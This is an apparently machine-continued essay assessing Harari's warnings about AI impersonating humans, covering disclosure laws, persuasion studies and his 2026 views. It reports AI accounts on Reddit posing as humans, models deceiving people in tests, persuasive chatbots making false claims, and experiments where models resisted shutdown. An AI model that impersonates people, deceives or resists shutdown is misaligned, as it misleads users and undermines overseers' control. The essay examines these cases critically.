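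The philosopher Eric Schliesser, a former student of Dennett's who had commented on a draft of the essay, doubted the history behind it. In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) argued that counterfeit money mainly hurt the sovereign, who paid salaries and collected taxes in his own currency and lost an important means of power if others could make it. In many periods forged money even helped trade, because there were too few gold and silver coins. Countries abolished the death penalty for forgery as power passed to parliaments, and Schliesser suspects they had noticed that a large, pluralist society could survive some forgery.

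Tim Worstall, one of Dennett's readers, separated two crimes that Dennett had treated as one. Some forgers made coins from cheap metal, which destroyed confidence, while others used the right metal but bypassed the royal mint, which cost the king his fee. Worstall suggested a similar distinction between an AI that fakes being human and one that merely comes from the wrong people. The distinction is a useful warning about lobbying, because established AI companies could present a rule against unlicensed competitors as a defence of public trust.

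The historical objection weakens the case for Dennett's penalties more than the case for the ban itself. Whatever kings cared about, a seller who accepted a brass coin as gold was also a victim, as is someone who sends money to a fiancée who doesn't exist. Schliesser accepts that the risk is real and wants governments to start drafting careful laws, but he thinks they have more time than Dennett thought, because voting in parliament, marriage and much else still happen in person, and banks already have elaborate procedures against impostors.

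That reassurance has weakened for anything that happens over a phone or a screen. Marcus (2026), in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, describes software that can phone people and pretend to be human, and a Canadian who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to a deepfake of Prime Minister Mark Carney. Physical presence is still good evidence, but few people ask for it before they invest.

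More seriously, Schliesser also fears that people afraid of deception will overreact, and that governments trying to stop machines from posing as humans will build a surveillance society. Open networks are useful partly because strangers can join them without showing identification. Musk's rule and Worldcoin's scanner are small steps toward such surveillance, and a law that jails executives would give every platform a reason to take larger ones.

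In *Nexus*, Harari answers the free-speech objection by arguing that bots have no rights, so banning them violates nobody's. But the person who runs a bot does have rights, and so do the people who want to read it. A better defence is that the ban doesn't restrict what a bot can publish, as long as readers know it is a bot. This defence works well for a fully automatic account, but less well for an immigrant who has a chatbot rewrite her posts in good English, because the opinions are hers and an "AI" label would mislead readers about that. A workable law has to define how much AI help a person can use before her account counts as a bot.

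Protecting anonymity is harder. Harari's rule allows a dissident to write under a false name, since she is still human. But if the platform makes her prove that she is a person, a company or ministry may be able to connect the proof to her. Engineers can design certificates that confirm someone is a unique human without revealing who they are, but the dissident would still have to trust the issuer, which might be the government she is criticising. Marking AIs avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it even though it catches fewer cheats.

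### What the laws require

The EU and the American states have mostly chosen to make AIs identify themselves. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is the closest to what Harari asked for in April 2023. It divides the duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it professionally. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that providers must design their systems to inform users that they are dealing with an AI, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it or taken editorial control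 of it.

A provider need not tell users they are dealing with an AI if that would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person". In *European Commission Press Release* (2026), the law firm Seyfarth Shaw expects this exception to be very limited and notes that helpdesk chatbots generally don't qualify under the Commission's guidelines. The notice must come no later than the first interaction, and companion chatbots may have to repeat it. The guidelines are not binding. In *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, the European Commission approved a draft and left formal adoption until the translations were ready.

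Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. That is a lot of money, but it is a very different threat from 20 years in prison, because the company pays the fine and the executive stays free.

Harari most wanted to frighten social media platforms, but Article 50 puts its duties on those who build or use the AI, and a platform does not take them on merely because fake people have accounts there. The rules also exclude some purely personal uses, including, to Seyfarth Shaw's surprise, deepfakes that people share on social media in a personal capacity. When a chatbot discloses that it is an AI, the notice reaches only its user, who already knew. If he copies its replies into an argument with strangers, they won't learn that an AI wrote them unless a separate duty applies to him or somebody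 checks the hidden mark.

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, those designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require providers to disclose clearly that the user is communicating with an AI. Some require this at the start and others repeatedly. Washington's law is the strictest because it requires providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human, while several other states forbid this only with minors. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

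Most of these laws cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations, and Hawaii's is the only one that doesn't exempt chatbots used for business purposes. Legislators were responding more to worries about children and suicide than to worries about elections. As a result, the states require disclosure mainly where deception is least likely, because somebody who downloads a companion app usually knows it is a chatbot. Most of the laws don't cover Harari's own example, an anonymous bot arguing about Ukraine.

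New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that takes effect on 1 January. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the law forbids companion chatbots from suggesting to anyone under 18 that they are real people with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child. It also bans flattery and messages that encourage secrecy. The law is closer to Pasquale's rule than to Harari's because it restricts what feelings a chatbot may feign even after disclosing that it is a machine. It makes the developer responsible for compliance. The state attorney general can sue, and a court could order damages, the destruction of data or the shutdown of the chatbot. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, warned that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which could make it hard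 to tell ordinary responsiveness from illegal behaviour.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, wants a federal law that forbids anyone to present machine output as human. He would also stop chatbots from saying "I". This follows from Dennett's argument in The Atlantic that people naturally treat anything that talks sensibly as a person, and that even experts find this almost impossible to resist. If he was right, everything a chatbot says after a disclosure at the top of the screen works against that disclosure.

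### Does telling people make a difference?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this for political messages. In July 2024 the researchers asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant then read a message in favour of the policy, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing.

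The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, with an estimated effect of 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The experiment could have missed a small effect, but is unlikely to have missed one larger than a fifth of the messages' total effect. Of the people who saw the label, 94.6% believed it, so they had not simply ignored it.

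Gallegos and colleagues consider the group without a label the right comparison for a labelling law, because human writing would normally carry none. For a ban on counterfeit humans, the group told that a human had written the message is at least as relevant, because those participants were reading AI text passed off as a person's. Compared with that group, the AI label reduced persuasion by 1.04 points, which was not statistically significant. After the researchers removed participants who had not believed their label, the effect was −1.82 points, with an interval from −3.74 to 0.10. This result is borderline, so stopping the deception could still have a modest benefit. Older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points.

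Other studies have found larger penalties. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human. It also reports that people liked vaccine messages less when the label named an AI instead of a health authority. But people can rate a message poorly and still change their minds, and Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people changed their minds. Awkwardly for Harari, the survey also reports that disclosure made very little difference when the AI had tailored its messages to the reader's personality, which is the kind of persuasion he fears.

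None of this evidence covers bots that spend months befriending someone. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, and gave each participant one calm, factual text. Such a text persuades through its evidence, so it matters little who wrote it. But in a friendship or romance, many people would stop replying if they learned that the other party was a machine. Disclosure should therefore work best against fraud, though swindlers are the people least likely to obey a disclosure rule.

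The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that repeated reminders help people who knowingly chose a chatbot as a companion. In their February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that reminders could increase the distress of users who are already isolated. WUWM (2026) reported that a reminder might also encourage people to confide more, although what they tell a chatbot lacks the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

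Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued for the harm without running an experiment, so it remains a possibility that legislators should test before requiring a notice every few hours. They accept that well-timed reminders may be useful in some settings. Their objection also hardly applies to a single notice at the start of a conversation, which would have satisfied Harari's original request.

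## What happened to the predictions (2024 to 2026)

Harari hedged most of his April 2023 forecasts. In the speech, he said that AI "might" write the scriptures of new cults, that people "might soon" argue online with bots they took for humans, and that there was "a chance" that advertising would collapse. He was firmer about the present, saying that AI had "just gained the ability to mass-produce intimacy". One of his few unhedged forecasts was that AI culture would go further beyond its human models every year, but he gave no way to measure that. The hedged forecasts are hard to refute because the events could still happen, but we can ask whether events have moved in the direction he described, and for the reasons he gave.

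### The 2024 election

Harari asked his audience to imagine what mass-produced manifestos, fake news and holy scriptures would do to the 2024 US presidential race. He didn't say what the effect would be, but he clearly expected a large one.

The best-known fake was a phone call to thousands of New Hampshire voters in January 2024, in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had commissioned it, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million.

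Later reviews found much less AI-made election misinformation than many people had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world, which the magazine WIRED had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, and thought that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections.

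Meta's figure has a weakness, since fact-checkers can only label the AI content they recognise, and written posts show few signs of whether AI produced them. Still, the result is roughly what Simon, Altay and Mercier predicted in 2023, that misinformation would not reach many more readers just because it became easier to produce. Harris and Raskin's bolder forecast, that 2024 would be "the last human election", was wrong on any ordinary reading, because people ran both campaigns. The prediction they made with Harari, that humans might no longer run the 2028 race, has yet to be tested.

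### How much can a chatbot change someone's mind?

The election reviews counted fakes that people had noticed. Harari was at least as worried about people's conversations with AI, which leave reviewers much less to count. The evidence on those conversations supports him more than the election reviews do.

Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues published the largest trial, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, had a short conversation with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and what information it had about the participant.

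The chatbots persuaded people, and conversation was considerably more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Over a third of the effect remained a month later. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Combining the most effective methods moved opinion by about 16 points on average.

But personalisation, the skill that worried Harari most in a bot, added less than one point. The most persuasive models were those that made the most factual claims, and they also got more of them wrong. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on giving information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the false claims were what persuaded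 people.

Harari was right that AI can persuade through conversation, but it seems to do so more by producing many plausible arguments than by exploiting a person's weaknesses. The conversations lasted minutes, though, and a bot that had talked with someone for a year might make better use of what it had learned about them. The researchers also paid people to take part, whereas a campaign would have to get voters to start the conversation and stay in it.

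Opinions about candidates are harder to move. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested this in the United States before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. These effects are small, but larger than those earlier studies found for political advertisements. A 3.9-point shift could matter in a close election, although most people who move that far will still vote the same way.

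### The bots on Reddit

Harari's example of a stranger who turns out to be a bot came true on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025, when researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview. Users of this forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them, which broke the forum's rules. Some claimed a personal history, including one that posed as a rape victim and another that posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

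For some of the comments, a second model first read the user's past posts and guessed their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics. In a draft of their results, the researchers wrote that their comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Tailored comments succeeded 18% of the time and untailored ones 17%, so personalisation again added almost nothing. The researchers also wrote that no user had said they suspected an AI was behind the accounts.

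The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Users were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. Other researchers therefore have only a draft, which they can't properly check. The comparison also somewhat favours the bots, because many human comments on a forum are hasty, while the team selected the best of several AI replies before posting. And people go to r/changemyview to be persuaded, but most of them don't approach an argument about abortion that way.

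Even so, this is the closest real case to what Harari feared. Nobody had to break into anything, and the bots did well on a forum where people are unusually attentive to arguments. The experiment became known because the researchers told the moderators about it, which a political operation would have had no reason to do.

### Attachment without deception

There is no longer much doubt that people become attached to chatbots. It is less clear what the attachment does to them.

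In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of subject. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, and they spent less time with other people.

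The trial doesn't establish that chatbots make people lonely. The researchers randomised the type of conversation but not the amount, so people who were already lonely may have talked more. There was also no comparison group without a chatbot. The trial didn't examine whether dependent users became easier to influence, which is the political part of Harari's argument.

A better test of how strong the attachment can be came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model known for its warmth, from ChatGPT. Users mourned it "in deeply personal terms", as IBM put it, and some described losing a friend or a partner. OpenAI gave the model back to paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that was still hundreds of thousands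 of people.

The protests show that people will pressure a company for the sake of a model but, like Blake Lemoine's case, they don't show that a model can direct anyone's purchases or votes. These users also knew they were talking to an AI, so a ban on counterfeit humans would have made no difference to them.

### Scriptures with few believers

Harari's forecast about religion has come true in a small way. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and AI researcher in New Zealand, let two copies of the model Claude talk to each other, and they produced a mock religion based on an obscene internet picture. His bot Truth Terminal then promoted it on X. An anonymous person created a cryptocurrency named after the joke, the bot endorsed it, and its market value briefly passed $1 billion in November. Few people can have bought it out of faith, so the case fits Harari's theory of money much better than his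 forecast about holy books.

A more serious case appeared in 2025. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, described chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, that took on a mystical personality during long conversations and wrote about spirals, recursion and awakening. Their users posted the texts online, sometimes with "seeds", passages that others could paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar personality. Journalists later called this "spiralism". Unlike with QAnon, the AI wrote the texts and people spread them, as Harari had imagined. Some of these users were plainly sincere. But Lopez worked from online posts, from which we can't determine how many believers there were, and the movement has no agreed scripture or organisation.

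In January 2026, within days of the launch of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, some of the agents founded "Crustafarianism", a religion with its own scriptures and prophets, whose followers were also agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and any owner could tell an agent what to post.

None of these movements is nearly as large as QAnon, which Harari credited with millions of followers. AI made scripture almost effortless to write, but writing was never the difficult part of founding a religion.

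### Search and advertising

Harari's clearest economic warning was that the whole advertising industry might collapse "within a very short time", because people would ask an AI oracle what to buy. This hasn't happened. Google's search advertising revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, to about $198 billion in 2024 and more than $220 billion in 2025, according to its parent company, Alphabet. The media company GroupM estimated that worldwide advertising revenue passed $1 trillion for the first time in 2024.

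He was more accurate about how people would look for information. Google now puts AI-written answers above many of its search results, so it has become an oracle itself. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. People who get a summary may be asking different questions, so the summary may not explain the whole gap, but the low click rate is bad for publishers who depend on visitors.

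Advertising, meanwhile, has followed users into the oracle. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026.

### How Harari put the claim in 2026

In his mid-2026 talk *The next 50 years*, Harari again called language the operating system of civilisation and asked what happens when something alien takes control of it. He added that AI may be language freeing itself from the apes who used to carry it, rather than a machine that has learned language.

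Harari now makes a bolder claim than he did in 2023, when he said AI might write a cult's scriptures. At Davos in January 2026, he said that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", and he listed law, books and religion, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He repeated the line in London in October. His claim still has the same gap, since writing better judgments doesn't give anyone a judge's authority.

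His most important addition in 2026 was a second answer to that problem, after the AI bureaucrat of 2024. He told leaders at Davos that they must soon decide whether to recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property, sue and speak freely. The law already recognises corporations as persons, as well as rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India. Harari said this had been only a legal fiction until now, because human executives or trustees made the decisions, whereas an AI could make them itself. In the mid-2026 talk he described companies with no human shareholders, managers or trustees, and said that Argentina's government had just announced plans to allow them. fullofnoises noted in *Sounding Off* that he had attacked the idea in the Financial Times on 8 June, comparing such companies to the Dutch East India Company.

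Legal personhood repairs the weak point in Harari's claim that language is a "master key" to the banks, because an AI that was a legal person could hold the account itself. But a legislature would have to grant that status, and it can refuse. The danger therefore depends much less on AI's skill with language than on a law that anyone can read before parliament votes on it.

Harari's distinction between a tool and an agent underlies the legal question. He had already drawn it in 2024 and now starts almost every talk with it. He told El País in July that a knife doesn't decide whether to cut salad or commit murder, but an AI weapon could choose its target and invent a new weapon. His example of AI having its own ideas was AlphaGo, which beat a champion at Go in 2016 with a new way of playing. At Davos he told the story of the British king Vortigern, who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight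 his enemies and then lost his country to the mercenaries. He said leaders understand that human mercenaries may rebel, but don't expect it of AI.

He also said there that the last four years had shown that AI agents can "acquire the will to survive" and have learned to lie. The claim about lying is well supported, since researchers have caught models deceiving people in tests. The claim about survival reads too much into experiments in which models resisted being shut down, often in situations that researchers had designed to elicit resistance. A system can avoid shutdown because it has a task to finish, without wanting to live. This may not matter much for Harari's argument, because the agents are just as dangerous whatever their motives.

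The neuroscientist Irene Tracey, who chaired the session, was more hopeful. She argued that nobody would value a robot that outran Usain Bolt as much as Bolt himself, so people might go on valuing human authors. Harari asked her to choose between a human financial adviser with a life story and an AI that had none but gave better advice. Both had a point, because people read novels partly for the author but hire advisers mostly for the results. The institutions that Harari worries about are closer to financial advice than to novels.

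Harari now gives finance much of the attention he gave propaganda in 2023. In an August interview with The Economist, which ИноСМИ published in Russian as *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he said that AI would create financial instruments too complicated for any human to follow. In a crash, a president would have to do what the AI advised without knowing why. He also agreed with Elon Musk that money would disappear within ten years, because AI would take over the financial system. These two predictions don't fit together well, because a system full of instruments that nobody understands would still have money in it.

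On intimacy, he has become more specific about what he wants governments to do. cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* (2026), a commentary on the same interview, reports that he wanted immediate bans on legal personhood for AI and on AIs that impersonate humans or pretend to be conscious. He also urged voters to ask politicians how they would stop companies selling AI companions to children. The ban on feigned consciousness goes beyond his 2023 proposal on counterfeit humans, and would affect the people who mourned GPT-4o. His own view on whether AIs have feelings has softened a little. At Davos he said there was "zero evidence" that AIs feel anything, but in the mid-2026 talk he said that we don't know and that science has no test for it.

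Harari's April 2023 argument hardly mentioned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was meant to work without it. Superintelligence was central to what he said in London on 5 October 2026. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that there is no known case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. This overlooks shareholders and voters, who often control people cleverer than themselves with the help of laws and rival experts. Admittedly, no shareholder has faced a gap as wide as the one between a chicken and a human. But the argument then depends on how wide the gap between humans and AI becomes, and Harari says only that it is likely to be at least as big.

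Harari's policy has changed more than his diagnosis. In March 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause on anything stronger than GPT-4. When the journalist Maria Ressa later asked him in London whether AI development should stop or pause, he said that this was "obviously not what we advocate". He said companies should use existing AI in medicine and transport, and not race to superintelligence. The "existing AIs" he now accepts are all much stronger than GPT-4.

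Harari's dates have changed less than his tone suggests. In September 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he compared AI to an amoeba that could become a T. rex within 10 or 20 years, or between 2033 and 2043. In August 2026 he told The Economist that AI would take over in ten years if the race continued, which falls inside the earlier range, though he insisted that this was not inevitable. He still gives 2028 as a warning date, but El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes him only as saying that we might by then have crossed "some critical thresholds", which is much vaguer than his earlier warning about a presidential race that humans no longer run.

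He did not take back any of the April 2023 forecasts, including the one about advertising, at Davos or in the mid-2026 talk. In November Microsoft's magazine published *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), his conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. They discussed whether far greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. Harari had already given his answer in the mid-2026 talk, when he said that humans could end up like horses, whose lives depend on a financial system they don't know exists. He had been less gloomy about the present at Davos, where Tracey asked him how universities could keep people thinking and he told her that, for now, "we still think better."
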